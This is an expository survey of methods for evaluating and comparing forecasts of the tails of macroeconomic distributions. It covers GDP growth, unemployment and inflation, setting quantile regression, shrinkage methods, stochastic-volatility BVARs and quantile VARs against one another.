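Two models can also produce the same forecasts even if neither contains the other. This can happen, for example, when both include lagged growth and each adds a different useless predictor. An analyst usually doesn't know beforehand whether the models overlap in this way. In *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024) add a small random disturbance to both the numerator and the denominator of the Diebold–Mariano statistic, so the analyst doesn't need a preliminary test.

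### Whether one forecast adds to another

A model with a worse average score can still contain information that the better one lacks. Giacomini and Komunjer (2005), in *Evaluation and combination of conditional quantile forecasts*, test for this by finding the weights a and b for which the combined forecast

a × (forecast A) + b × (forecast B)

has the lowest quantile score. If a = 1 and b = 0, forecast B adds nothing to forecast A, and A is said to encompass B. A second test reverses the roles. If the data reject both hypotheses, each forecast adds something and a combination should beat either one. The method works for nested and non-nested models and, like Giacomini and White's, includes estimation error.

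This differs from a test of average scores. In the unemployment example from the previous section, the regression and the constant nearly tied at the median, so a Diebold–Mariano test would find no difference between them. But an equally weighted average of the two, which is the same as halving the regression's slopes, beat both.

In the tails, few outcomes determine the weights on the two forecasts, and when the forecasts are similar, many pairs of weights fit about equally well. A failure to reject can then mean either that the second forecast adds nothing or that the sample is too small to tell.

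### When one quarter dominates the average

Suppose model A has an average score of 0.38 at the 10th percentile over 139 quarters, and model B has 0.39. In the next quarter, a pandemic makes output fall at an annual rate of 30 percent. A's 10th-percentile forecast was 0 and B's was −2, so their scores for that quarter are 27.0 and 25.2. Over all 140 quarters, A averages 0.570 and B 0.567. A single quarter has reversed the ranking and accounts for about a third of each model's total score.

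The quantile score somewhat limits how much one extreme outcome can affect the comparison. At the 10th percentile, the two scores can differ by at most 0.9 times the distance between the forecasts, however bad the outcome. The following quarter can affect the comparison more, because the collapse then enters the models as lagged growth and may drive their forecasts far apart.

A plot of cumulative score differences shows which quarters produce a model's lead. The analyst adds up the benchmark's score minus the competitor's from the first test quarter onward, so the line rises whenever the competitor does better. In the tails, the line is uneven even without a pandemic. In the opening example, with −1 as the benchmark, it falls by 0.1 in each ordinary quarter and jumps by 0.9 after each bad one. A lead built over several separate episodes is more convincing than one from a single jump.

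Amburgey and McCracken's plots for the 5th percentile show a continued benefit from adding financial conditions up to 2019, then a steep decline during the pandemic. They left the pandemic out of their formal tests because its outliers would have obscured the earlier pattern. The exclusion is defensible, but it also selects the sample by outcome, removing a period in which the richer model did badly. Reporting results with and without those quarters shows how much depends on them.

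Carriero and colleagues plotted how average scores changed as they extended the test period through 2021. The ranking of methods was mostly stable, and relative accuracy usually changed more sharply around the 2007–2009 recession than during the pandemic.

Pandemic quarters that are excluded from the scores can still be in the estimation sample. An extreme outcome has limited influence on a quantile regression, because the estimates depend on which side of the fitted line it falls, not how far away it is. An extreme value of a predictor can still change the slope of the line. The analyst should therefore state which quarters were used to estimate the models and which were scored.

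### Many comparisons and selective reporting

The number of tail comparisons grows quickly. Korobilis and Schröder (2023), in *Monitoring multicountry macroeconomic risk*, forecast inflation and industrial production in nine euro-area countries and evaluate both tails, which makes 36 comparisons with each rival model at each horizon. If all the models were equally good and the tests independent, testing at the 5 percent level would produce 1.8 significant differences on average, and the chance of at least one would be 84 percent. Because euro-area countries share shocks, false wins are likely to cluster, which can look like a consistent pattern.

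Carriero and colleagues compare up to six methods with plain quantile regression in five applications, at 11 percentiles and three horizons, which makes more than 900 comparisons. With one-sided tests at the 10 percent level, more than 90 could be significant by chance. They base their recommendation on the size of the gains and on whether the gains recur across applications, horizons and percentiles, which is more reliable than picking out the significant results.

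Holm's method formally adjusts for multiple tests. The analyst orders m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false rejection at 5 percent or less, provided the individual tests are valid. With 36 tests, however, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0014, and few tail comparisons on macroeconomic data can meet that threshold.

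It is usually better to name one or two main comparisons before computing any test scores and to label the rest as exploratory. An adjustment for multiple comparisons works only if it covers every comparison the analyst ran, including those left out of the paper. A table that reports results for the 5th percentile in one country and the 10th in another, without explanation, suggests that some results were left out.

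To compare their 60 versions, Amburgey and McCracken regressed the logarithm of each version's average score on indicators for its design choices, such as a rolling window or the inclusion of financial conditions. They ran a separate regression for each percentile and horizon. The coefficients summarise all 60 versions, so the result doesn't depend on which one happened to do best.

### A difference that is not significant

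An insignificant difference is often weak evidence that two models are equally good. In the earlier example, growth has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A forecast of the 10th percentile that is always one point too high has an expected score 15 percent worse than that of the true percentile, but a two-sided test at the 5 percent level on 134 independent quarters would detect the difference less than half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 300 quarters, or 75 years. If the forecast were 0.6 points too high, its expected score would be about 5 percent worse, and detecting that difference with the same probability would take more than 200 years.

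Even daily data don't always show which model forecasts better. In Dimitriadis and Puke's comparison of forecasts for the 1st percentile of stock returns, the 2 percent gap between HAR and GARCH was not significant at the 1 percent level, despite 3,617 test days.

A confidence interval for the difference is more informative than reporting only that the difference is "not significant". With three outcomes below both forecasts in the opening example, the 95 percent interval for the average difference runs from about −0.12 to 0.22, so the data are consistent with a clear advantage for either forecast. To conclude that a simpler model is just as good, the analyst should decide beforehand how much worse its score could acceptably be, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit.

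## What adding predictors does at each percentile

Extra predictors improve a percentile forecast when the signal they add outweighs the noise from estimating their coefficients. For US unemployment, a large data set helps at the upper percentiles but hardly at all at the lower ones. For GDP growth it can help in both tails, but the gains depend on how the model combines the predictors and on how much information the benchmark already contains.

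### 130 predictors of unemployment

Chi and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence because they vary complexity in small steps at seven percentiles. They forecast next month's change in the US unemployment rate from 130 monthly series on the labour market, prices, credit, asset prices and other parts of the economy. For each value of the complexity index r, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, they search over penalties and over networks with up to two hidden layers, then choose the combination whose r is closest to that value.

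The table shows results from 2000 on. The first row is the average score of the unconditional quantile, divided by τ(1 − τ). The other rows show changes from that score, with standard errors in parentheses. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Complexity r | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (score) | 63.69 | 54.04 | 79.56 |
| 0.1 | −0.24 (2.89) | −2.52 (2.08) | −9.10 (6.20) |
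| 0.3 | +3.33 (4.11) | −1.87 (3.09) | −19.94 (10.71) |
| 0.5 | +10.43 (4.76) | +1.55 (3.88) | −17.57 (10.98) |
| 0.7 | +28.15 (6.55) | +6.48 (3.16) | −5.90 (9.33) |
| 1.0 | +24.08 (6.66) | +27.20 (4.94) | +4.98 (8.31) |

At the 10th percentile, no value of r improves the score by more than 0.4 percent, and every value above 0.1 does worse than the constant. The score is 16 percent worse than the constant's at r = 0.5 and 38 percent worse without shrinkage, and both losses are more than two standard errors from zero. At the 90th percentile, r = 0.3 improves the score by 25 percent. Every r up to 0.7 beats the constant there, so a forecaster could get the penalty quite wrong and still improve the score.

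These estimates are imprecise. The gain at the 90th percentile is only 1.9 standard errors from zero. At the 10th percentile, a 95 percent interval for r = 0.1 runs from about 9 percent better than the constant to 9 percent worse, so the predictors could still contain a modest signal about falling unemployment.

For each percentile, the next table shows how the r with the best score in 1980–1999 did afterwards. A forecaster could have chosen that r in 2000 with the information available then.

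| Percentile | r chosen on 1980–1999 | Change in score from 2000 | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.1 | −0.1% | 0.1 |
| 10th | 0.1 | −0.4% | 4.5 |
| 25th | 0.1 | −1.8% | 3.4 |
| Median | 0.1 | −4.7% | 3.8 |
| 75th | 0.3 | −11.8% | 9.1 |
| 90th | 0.3 | −25.1% | 13.5 |
| 95th | 0.1 | −17.4% | 8.1 |

The gains rise steadily from the 5th percentile to the 90th and are still large at the 95th. This pattern is more persuasive than any single entry, although all seven entries come from the same months and largely the same predictors.

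The exception is at the 5th percentile, where r = 0.2 improved the score by 5.6 percent from 2000 on, with a standard error of 1.5 points. In 1980–1999 the same setting improved the score by 0.6 percent with a standard error of 8.6 points, so a forecaster in 2000 had no reason to choose it. The 1.5-point standard error is also suspect because few outcomes fall this far into the tail.

For unemployment, the lower tail represents good outcomes. The model without predictors is competitive at forecasting how far unemployment might fall, but does worse than models with predictors at forecasting how far it might rise. This may be partly because the published unemployment rate has one decimal place and usually moves by no more than 0.2 points in a month, so a constant forecast of a small decline is often exactly right.

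Chi and colleagues also forecast the monthly growth of industrial production, where the lower tail is the adverse one. In their charts, the lower percentiles are the ones that move predictably. They publish no scores for this series, so the size of the gain is unknown, but the charts suggest that the unemployment result may not apply to the lower tail of output. Their charts for the change in unemployment over a full year again show predictable movement in the upper percentiles.

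The gains come from the predictors and the shrinkage, and hardly at all from the hidden layers. When Chi and colleagues restrict the network to be linear, the best improvement from 2000 on is 19.92 at the 90th percentile and 0.37 at the 10th, compared with 19.94 and 0.24 for the full model. The two sets of forecasts look nearly identical in the charts for all three targets. Without shrinkage, the full model is much worse than the linear one at the median but better at the 10th percentile.

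The loss function used for estimation made a more visible difference. After the pandemic began, forecasts fitted by least squares became erratic, while median forecasts fitted to the quantile score remained plausible. So in a sample that includes 2020, a model with many predictors may do badly on mean error partly because of the estimation method.

The exercise ignores data revisions and the staggered release of monthly statistics. Some of the 130 series were not available in their present form on the forecast date. Using them in that form probably helps the models that include them and cannot help the constant, so the gains at the upper percentiles are likely to be somewhat too large. The lack of a gain at the 10th percentile is harder to attribute to these omissions, since the predictors did not improve the forecast there even with this advantage.

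### Two, nine and 29 predictors of GDP growth

Carriero and colleagues (2022) vary the number of predictors for a target whose lower tail contains the bad outcomes. Three of their five applications forecast US GDP growth from 1985 to 2019.

The small growth model uses lagged growth and the Chicago Fed's index of financial conditions. The nine-predictor version replaces the index with its four subindexes and adds two corporate bond spreads, the growth of credit relative to GDP and an index of national economic activity. The largest version has 29 predictors, including retail sales, housing starts, business surveys, price indices and the financial conditions index. The first forecast, in 1985, used about 54 quarters of data, fewer than two for each coefficient in the largest model.

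The table gives scores for four ways of using the 29 predictors, relative to plain quantile regression on the small set. An asterisk marks an improvement significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test.

| Horizon and method | 5th | 10th | Median | 90th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One quarter ahead* | | | | | |
| Ridge penalty | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.89* | 0.92* | 0.88* |
| Average of one-indicator regressions | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86* | 0.79* |
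| Partial quantile regression | 0.74* | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92* |
| Bayesian, Minnesota prior | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77* | 0.71* |
| *Four quarters ahead* | | | | | |
| Ridge penalty | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.88* | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Average of one-indicator regressions | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.88* | 0.93* | 0.93* |
| Partial quantile regression | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Bayesian, Minnesota prior | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.86* | 0.82* |

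The largest lower-tail gain is 30 percent, for partial quantile regression at the 5th percentile four quarters ahead, and it is significant only at the 10 percent level. If the 5th percentile forecasts are correct, about seven outcomes in 140 quarters should fall below them, and because growth is measured over four quarters, several of those may belong to the same recession. At the 10th percentile the gain shrinks to 12 percent and is not significant.

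With the same 29 predictors, the ridge model does worse than the small model at both lower percentiles and both horizons. At the median, ridge is 11 or 12 percent better than the small model, while partial quantile regression is only 1 percent better. The apparent effect of adding predictors therefore depends on the method used. Comparing the small model with ridge alone would suggest that 29 predictors help in the centre and hurt in the lower tail, while comparing it with partial quantile regression alone would suggest nearly the opposite.

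Part of the explanation may be that the methods estimate different numbers of coefficients in their final regressions. Partial quantile regression first regresses growth on each of the 28 indicators separately, at the percentile of interest, and uses the slopes to combine the indicators into one index. Its final regression then has three coefficients, as many as the small model, for a constant, lagged growth and the index. Ridge estimates a separate slope for every predictor and shrinks them all with a single penalty.

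But four quarters ahead, partial quantile regression, which uses a single index, scores worse than the small model at the 90th and 95th percentiles. The Minnesota prior, which also keeps every slope, improves on the small model's scores by 14 and 18 percent at those percentiles. No method in the table is best in both tails.

Gains from the larger set are more reliable in the upper tail of growth than in the lower one. One quarter ahead, the Minnesota prior improves the score by 23 percent at the 90th percentile and 29 percent at the 95th, and both gains are significant at the 1 percent level. At the 10th and 5th percentiles its gains are 11 and 9 percent, and neither is significant. (The text of the paper mentions a 26 percent gain in the right tail from partial quantile regression, but in its table that figure belongs to the 5th percentile.)

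The benchmark here is a regression on financial conditions, which are mainly informative about the lower tail. This leaves a new predictor more to explain at the upper tail, even though the upper tail of growth is the benign one and should be hard to predict. When Carriero and colleagues tried the indicators one at a time, the index of national activity and some of the financial subindexes were the most predictive of growth. The unemployment rate and the spread on top-rated corporate bonds helped particularly in the upper tail.

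### Shrinking the same predictors

Some of these comparisons vary only the shrinkage and keep the predictors fixed, which helps separate the effect of noise from that of information. For unemployment, Carriero and colleagues use its current rate, inflation, a credit spread, the gap between long and short interest rates, and credit growth relative to GDP. For inflation, they use its distance from long-run expectations, the gap between unemployment and its estimated normal rate, import prices, and credit growth. The table shows the range of scores across their shrinkage methods, relative to plain quantile regression on the same predictors.

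| Target and horizon | Predictors | 10th | Median | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1 quarter | 2 | 0.99–1.06 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Growth, 4 quarters | 2 | 1.00–1.07 | 0.91–0.96 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | 5 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.91–1.07 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | 5 | 0.75–0.94 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.67–0.93 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 4 | 0.91–0.99 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.87–0.94 |
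| Inflation, 4 quarters | 4 | 0.71–1.07 | 0.69–0.96 | 0.77–0.96 |

With two predictors of growth, shrinkage makes little difference in the tails. Estimating three coefficients adds little noise for shrinkage to remove, and at the 10th percentile shrinkage also weakens the response to financial conditions, which is the useful part of the forecast.

The gains at the median are larger than noise alone can explain. By the earlier formula for estimation error, estimating three coefficients worsens the median score by about 4 percent with the data available in 1985 and about 1 percent with that available in 2019, yet the best method improved the score by 8 or 9 percent. Perhaps the slopes estimated on the turbulent 1970s and early 1980s were too steep for the calmer decades that followed, and shrinkage happened to correct them.

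For unemployment one quarter ahead, by contrast, all six methods improve the 10th percentile forecast by between 8 and 15 percent, and every gain is significant at the 1 percent level. At the 90th percentile, the results range from 9 percent better to 7 percent worse. We would expect this if the predictors help predict rising unemployment but not falling unemployment.

The size of the lower-tail gains is harder to explain. With six coefficients, the formula for estimation error gives about 10 percent at the 10th percentile in 1985 and 4 percent by 2019. Gains of up to 15 percent suggest that something else was wrong with the unshrunk regression, such as slopes that had changed over time.

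Four quarters ahead, the biggest gains in unemployment forecasts move to the upper tail. Partial quantile regression improves the score by 33 percent at the 90th percentile and by 48 percent at the 95th. These figures depend on the three recessions between 1985 and 2019. Carriero and colleagues also caution that the method's tail forecasts can be very volatile at long horizons, which the score may not reveal.

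Full-sample significance was a poor guide to which predictors would help. At the longer horizons, most of the unemployment predictors had coefficients that looked significant, but few improved out-of-sample tail forecasts. One quarter ahead, credit growth relative to GDP helped consistently, most of all in the upper tail, where the two interest rate spreads also helped a little.

For inflation, shrinkage helps in both tails one quarter ahead. The largest gains are at the 95th percentile, where the six methods improve the score by 14 to 27 percent. None of the predictors helped consistently in that tail when tested alone, so the gains probably come from removing noise. Four quarters ahead, the results vary too much between methods to support a general conclusion about the lower tail. At the 5th percentile, averaging one-indicator regressions improves the score by 14 percent, while partial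 quantile regression worsens it by 42 percent.

Carriero and colleagues also tried stronger and weaker versions of the Minnesota prior. A stronger prior usually improved the unemployment and inflation forecasts and worsened those from the small growth model. This is consistent with the financial conditions index having a slope well away from zero and many of the other predictors having slopes close to zero.

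### Factor models and country panels

A factor model condenses a large data set into a few common movements. In *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong (2026) estimate seven factors from 116 monthly US series covering 1973 to 2023. Each factor has its own changing volatility. Shocks to a factor can be correlated with shocks to its volatility, and this correlation makes one tail move more than the other. The series respond to the factors with different strengths, so their tails have different shapes.

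The benchmark runs a separate quantile regression for each series on its own current value and the Chicago Fed's financial conditions index, then fits a skewed t-distribution to the resulting percentiles. Caldara and colleagues compare the models using a quantile-weighted CRPS that emphasises the tail they consider most relevant for each group.

| Group | Tail and horizon | Factor model better |
|---|---|---|
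| 60 growth series | Lower, 12 months | About 32 of 60 |
| 24 inflation series | Upper, 12 months | 22 of 24 |
| 32 financial series | Upper, 3 months | 26 of 32 |

For growth, most score ratios are very close to one and few differences are significant, so using 116 series doesn't clearly improve on forecasts from a regression with two predictors. For inflation, most differences are significant. The factor model includes a factor tied to inflation, while the benchmark has only the inflation series and an index of financial conditions.

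The comparison is mainly in-sample, which would normally favour the model with more parameters. The tie at the lower tail of growth is therefore stronger evidence against adding predictors there, while the larger model's win at the upper tail of inflation may partly reflect overfitting. An out-of-sample check on four series from 2007 to 2019 gave broadly similar rankings.

The estimates also suggest why a single financial index does so well for growth. Across the 116 series, differences in exposure to the financial conditions factor account for 38 percent of the variation in how lopsided the tails are. Differences in exposure to the consumption factor account for only 5 percent, although that exposure is among the largest in the data. One well-chosen summary of financial conditions therefore provides much of the large data set's benefit for forecasting the lower tail of output.

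Forecasters can also add data from other countries. *Soft-Noncrossing Bayesian Panel Quantile Regression for Measuring Climate Tail Risk* pools 33 countries and uses the same country-level predictors as its benchmark, which estimates each country separately. The pooled model has more observations for estimating the slopes and adds a common time effect that moves all percentiles in all countries together. From 2000 to 2023, the pooled model's average score one quarter ahead was 26 percent better than the benchmark's at the 10th percentile of growth, 32 percent better at the 5th and 51 percent better at the 1st.

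Estimation noise should produce this pattern, since it grows toward the extremes. Each separate regression has eight coefficients, and the first uses 82 quarters of data, too few to expect even one outcome below the 1st percentile. For a sample of that size, the formula for the loss from estimation noise gives about 14 percent at the 10th percentile and 22 percent at the 5th. The separate regressions did 35 and 47 percent worse than the pooled model, so the common time effect probably contributed as well.

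At the 10th percentile, the US score improved by 18 percent, but the scores for France, Canada, Spain and Saudi Arabia became 4 to 11 percent worse. The test period also includes 2020, when output collapsed almost everywhere at once, so the 33 countries provide much less independent evidence than 33 unrelated cases would. The comparison covers only the lower tail, so it can't show whether pooling helps more there than in the upper tail. Both models include the same measures of temperature shocks, so the result is evidence for pooling but doesn't test whether climate data improve the forecasts.

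### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the studies' different benchmarks. Chi and colleagues compare their models with a forecast that uses no predictors, so a gain means the predictors contain a usable signal. In the unemployment application of Carriero and colleagues, the benchmark is an unshrunk regression on the same predictors, so a gain means shrinkage removed more noise than signal. If the predictors are uninformative at some percentile, models should show no gain over the forecast without predictors, but shrinkage should show a large gain over the unshrunk regression.

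The short-horizon unemployment results are consistent with this. Using 130 predictors improved on the constant by 25 percent at the 90th percentile but by almost nothing at the 10th. Shrinking the five predictors improved on the unshrunk regression by 8 to 15 percent at the 10th percentile but had no consistent effect at the 90th. The two comparisons use different data, horizons and periods, but both suggest that the predictors are informative mainly about rising unemployment.

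For growth, the benchmark already includes the financial conditions index, so it draws on 105 series even though it has only three coefficients. In Amburgey and McCracken's comparison, adding that index cut lower-tail scores by about 30 percent. If the Minnesota prior with 29 predictors cuts the score at the 10th percentile by another 11 percent, the combined reduction is about 38 percent (0.70 × 0.89 = 0.62). At the 90th percentile, the same model cuts the score by 23 percent, not counting any contribution from the index. This calculation is rough because the two comparisons use different data and test periods, but it shows how the adverse tail can be more predictable overall even when the added predictors help more in the benign tail.

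When the two-predictor regression ties or wins at the lower tail of growth, the likely reason is that it already includes the predictor that matters most there. Replacing the regression with a constant would probably make the lower-tail forecasts much worse.

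## What freer functional forms and distributions do at each percentile

For US growth and unemployment, quantile regression, which assumes no shape for the distribution, has tended to forecast the adverse tail better than a BVAR-SV, which does assume one. The BVAR-SV has tended to forecast the benign tail better. For inflation, it has done better in both tails. Models with nonlinear terms or built-in skewness have forecast better at particular percentiles and horizons, but not consistently.

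### Quantile regression against stochastic volatility

The most detailed comparison is in the 2022 version of *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*. For growth, Carriero and colleagues use the familiar quantile regression on last quarter's growth and the Chicago Fed's financial conditions index. Their BVAR-SV uses more information, with four lags of growth, unemployment, inflation, the federal funds rate and the same index. A version with only growth and the index gave similar results, so the extra variables probably explain little of the difference between the two models.

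The table shows the BVAR-SV's score divided by that of quantile regression for 1985–2019, so numbers below 1 mean the BVAR-SV forecast better. Asterisks mark differences in either direction that are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Target | 5th | 10th | 90th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, one quarter ahead | 1.14 | 1.16* | 0.89* | 0.91* |
| Growth, average over four quarters | 1.02 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.88* |
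| Unemployment, change over four quarters | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Inflation over four quarters | 0.52* | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Carriero and colleagues conclude that the two methods are about equally accurate. That is fair at the 5th percentile of growth, where neither difference is significant, but at the 10th percentile one quarter ahead, the BVAR-SV is significantly worse, by 16 percent.

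Quantile regression does better in the adverse tails of growth and unemployment, probably because it gives each percentile its own slope on financial conditions. In the BVAR-SV, tighter conditions lower expected growth but don't directly widen the distribution, because the variance evolves independently of them. In the benign tails, financial conditions matter less, so separate slopes add mostly noise. The unemployment differences are not significant, so the pattern there is only suggestive.

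Coverage helps explain the growth results. One quarter ahead, 14 of the 140 outcomes should fall below a well-calibrated forecast of the 10th percentile. Thirteen fell below the quantile regression's forecasts and nine below the BVAR-SV's, which suggests that the BVAR-SV's forecasts were somewhat too low.

Both models' 90th percentiles were much too high, with only one or two outcomes above them instead of the expected 14. When nearly every outcome is below the forecast, the score is about a tenth of the average distance between forecast and outcome. The scores imply an average distance of about 4.3 points for quantile regression and 3.8 for the BVAR-SV. The BVAR-SV could therefore win in the upper tail without better information about booms, just by forecasting about half a point lower on average.

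For inflation, quantile regression uses past inflation, unemployment, financial conditions and a survey measure of long-run expectations, but 27 percent of outcomes fell below its 10th percentile, compared with 20 percent for the BVAR-SV. The estimation data for both models included the high inflation of the 1970s, and inflation was much lower in the forecast period. The BVAR-SV's shrinkage and drifting variance may have helped it adjust, although its 10th percentile was still too high.

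Evidence from other countries also favours models with a changing variance. Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting Global Growth-at-Risk*, compared autoregressions with GARCH errors to quantile regressions for a panel of OECD countries. Carriero and colleagues report that the GARCH models forecast growth risks better. GARCH models are among the simplest with a changing variance, so tail forecasts may not need a method designed for tails.

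### How easily the ranking changes

In the 2020 version of the same article, Carriero and colleagues found the BVAR-SV 11 percent better than quantile regression at the 10th percentile of growth four quarters ahead, but in the 2022 version it is 7 percent worse. The later version adds six forecasts, yet quantile regression's total score falls from about 41 to 37. Scores are never negative, so adding quarters can't lower the total, and the forecasts for the earlier quarters or the data used to score them must have changed. Revisions to the financial conditions index are one possible cause.

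The choice of financial indicator matters even more. Carriero and colleagues replaced the index with a measure of turbulence in financial markets and forecast growth one quarter ahead. The next table again gives ratios to quantile regression, with RMSE beside the score at the 5th percentile.

| Financial indicator | Test period | RMSE | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial conditions index | 1985–2018 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
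| Market turbulence | 1985–2011 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

The first row shows the split between mean error and the 5th percentile described earlier. With turbulence, the BVAR-SV instead loses on mean error by 27 percent and wins at the 5th percentile by 35 percent. The test periods differ, but the results reverse mainly because the quantile regressions gave wildly pessimistic forecasts with turbulence. At one point, their expected shortfall for the next quarter was below −30 percent. In more than 100 quarters, no outcome fell below either model's 5th percentile, but the BVAR-SV's forecasts were less extreme and changed little when the indicator changed.

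In forecasts four quarters ahead with the same indicator, the BVAR-SV lost its lead over quantile regression when the sample included the financial crisis. Its score at the 5th percentile was 40 percent better than quantile regression's for 1985–2007 but 3 percent worse for 1985–2011. Quantile regression's forecasts had looked far too pessimistic for two decades but became useful in the crisis. Over the longer period, 14 percent of outcomes fell below the BVAR-SV's 5th percentile and none fell below quantile regression's.

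The pandemic had the opposite effect. In the 2022 version, which uses the financial conditions index, adding 2020 and 2021 lowers the one-quarter ratio at the 5th percentile from 1.14 to 0.94. One forecast accounts for nearly all of that change. For the last quarter of 2020, quantile regression put the 5th percentile of growth at 13.5 percent and the 95th at −2.1 percent, so the percentiles crossed. Growth was about 4 percent, so at the 5th percentile quantile regression scores 9.0 and the BVAR-SV, which forecast −20 percent, scores 1.2. The difference of 7.8 about equals the whole shift in the two models' total scores.

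At the 95th percentile, the BVAR-SV's lead grew from 9 to 43 percent, again mostly because of one quarter. Quantile regression's 95th percentile for the third quarter of 2020 was −12 percent, but actual growth was 29 percent. The BVAR-SV's forecast of 19 percent was also too low, but its score was about 9, compared with 39 for quantile regression.

Quantile regression fits separate slopes at each percentile, so its percentiles can cross. Once the collapse and rebound of 2020 entered the data, its coefficient on lagged growth at the 95th percentile swung from 0.45 to −0.44. The BVAR-SV's forecast for the last quarter of the year instead widened to between −20 and 23 percent, which was too wide to be of much use, but its percentiles were in the right order. Sorting the quantile regression's crossed percentiles would have been an easy repair, and a fair comparison could include it.

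### Adding skewness

Carriero and colleagues build skewness into a model with changing variance by adding a common volatility factor to the equations for growth and the other variables. When the factor rises, it can lower expected growth and widen the distribution in the same quarter, so the forecast can have a longer lower tail. The plain BVAR-SV's one-quarter forecasts remain symmetric even when its mean and variance move together, as in the earlier two-period example.

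The extra flexibility improved some scores and worsened others. The next table shows the change in score from adding the factor, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Target, 1985–2019 | 5th | 10th | 90th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, one quarter ahead | −11% | −4% | −1% | −7% |
| Growth, average over four quarters | +9% | +5% | 0% | −5% |
| Unemployment, change over four quarters | −10% | −3% | −1% | −2% |
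| Inflation over four quarters | +44% | +19% | +2% | +1% |

At most forecast dates, the richer model didn't produce clearly skewed growth forecasts. A test rejected symmetry at 7 percent of dates one quarter ahead, close to the 5 percent expected by chance, and at 19 percent four quarters ahead. For inflation four quarters ahead, it rejected symmetry at 53 percent of dates, but this is also where the richer model did worst against the simpler model at the lower percentiles, so skewed forecasts are not necessarily more accurate.

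The BVAR-SV's errors may explain why there was little to gain for growth. Their kurtosis, a measure of how fat the tails are, was 6.6 for 1972–2019, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Dividing each error by the volatility estimated for its quarter lowers the kurtosis to 2.9 and leaves skewness of only 0.1. Changing volatility can therefore account for the fat tails. This check somewhat overstates how well the model fits, because the volatility estimates use the same errors and rise when an error is large. A full-sample average can also miss skewness that appears only around recessions.

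In simulations, the model with the volatility factor had a clear advantage only when skewness was marked. For the 2020 version, Carriero and colleagues generated 100 artificial data sets of 190 quarters from that model. Even on data it had generated, the model beat quantile regression at the 5th percentile by only 2 percent on average, and in just 58 of the 100 data sets. The plain BVAR-SV did about as well. For the 2022 version, they added simulations in which bad news for output immediately and strongly raised volatility, producing marked skewness. In these, the model with the volatility factor was clearly the most accurate, and the plain BVAR-SV still at least matched quantile regression.

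Other work is more favourable to skewness. In *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk*, Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella let the skewness of growth change over time. They found that the distribution becomes skewed toward bad outcomes before and during recessions, after financial conditions tighten. Boeck and colleagues list this model among those that do at least as well as quantile regression, which is a weaker result than beating a BVAR-SV, a model on the same list.

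Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), the most sceptical, found in *When Is Growth at Risk?* that their predictors gave no useful early warning about any feature of the growth distribution except its mean. If that is right, forecasters should put their effort into the central forecast and keep the rest of the distribution simple. A constant variance would then do about as well as a changing one. This is easier to test on a large set of variables than on growth alone.

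### Quantile VARs on 112 variables

*Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting* (Surprenant, 2025) provides such a test, and the strongest evidence for leaving the shape free. Surprenant forecasts 112 monthly US series up to 12 months ahead, from January 1980 to June 2022. Each model contains only the target series and the financial conditions index, with one lag of each. The models also share the same linear form for the expected value, so they differ mainly in how they treat the distribution around it.

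The quantile VAR extends quantile regression to several variables at once. Surprenant estimates each equation at 100 percentiles. To forecast, the procedure draws a percentile at random for each variable and uses the coefficients for that percentile to compute next month's values. It repeats this step from those values until it has a path 12 months long. Many simulated paths form the predictive distribution. The forecast percentiles come from ranking the simulated values, so they can't cross.

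Of the three competing models, one has normal errors with constant variance, one has GARCH errors and one has stochastic volatility. Surprenant counts a win for the quantile VAR when its score is significantly better at the 5 percent level.

| Competitor | Share of series won by the quantile VAR |
|---|---|
| Constant variance | 25–50%, depending on the horizon |
| GARCH | About 25% |
| Stochastic volatility | About 10% |

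The quantile VAR lost to the GARCH and stochastic volatility models in about 18 percent of series one month ahead and in 5 to 10 percent at longer horizons. If two models were equally good for every series, such a test would show each one winning in about 2.5 percent of them. The results against constant variance are therefore hard to reconcile with the view that only the mean is predictable, at least for monthly series in general.

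Surprenant concludes that the quantile VAR often improves on its competitors and almost never does significantly worse. This conclusion fits the comparison with the constant-variance model well, but it is too generous for the comparison with stochastic volatility. There, the quantile VAR wins and loses about equally often beyond one month, and seems to lose more often than it wins at one month. Much of the gain over the constant-variance model seems to come from letting the spread change, and less from leaving the shape free.

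The remaining significant improvements over GARCH often exceed 10 percent and sometimes 20 percent, especially for output and income, the labour market, and money and credit. Significant losses to stochastic volatility can also exceed 10 percent, mainly for prices and for interest and exchange rates.

The stochastic volatility model may be weaker than it needs to be. Its log variance follows a random walk, so a burst of volatility has no tendency to fade. The model did so badly for the oil price that Surprenant left the result off the chart. In the BVAR-SV of Carriero and colleagues, the prior pulls volatility back toward an average level, which is a safer assumption for forecasts a year ahead.

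These scores don't show whether the gains are in the lower or the upper tail, because they are CRPS values with weights of (2τ − 1)², which are 0.64 at both the 10th and 90th percentiles and zero at the median. A model that is more accurate at the 90th percentile but less accurate at the 10th could still get a better overall score. Separate results for the two tails would be especially useful for the labour market, where the quantile VAR did best.

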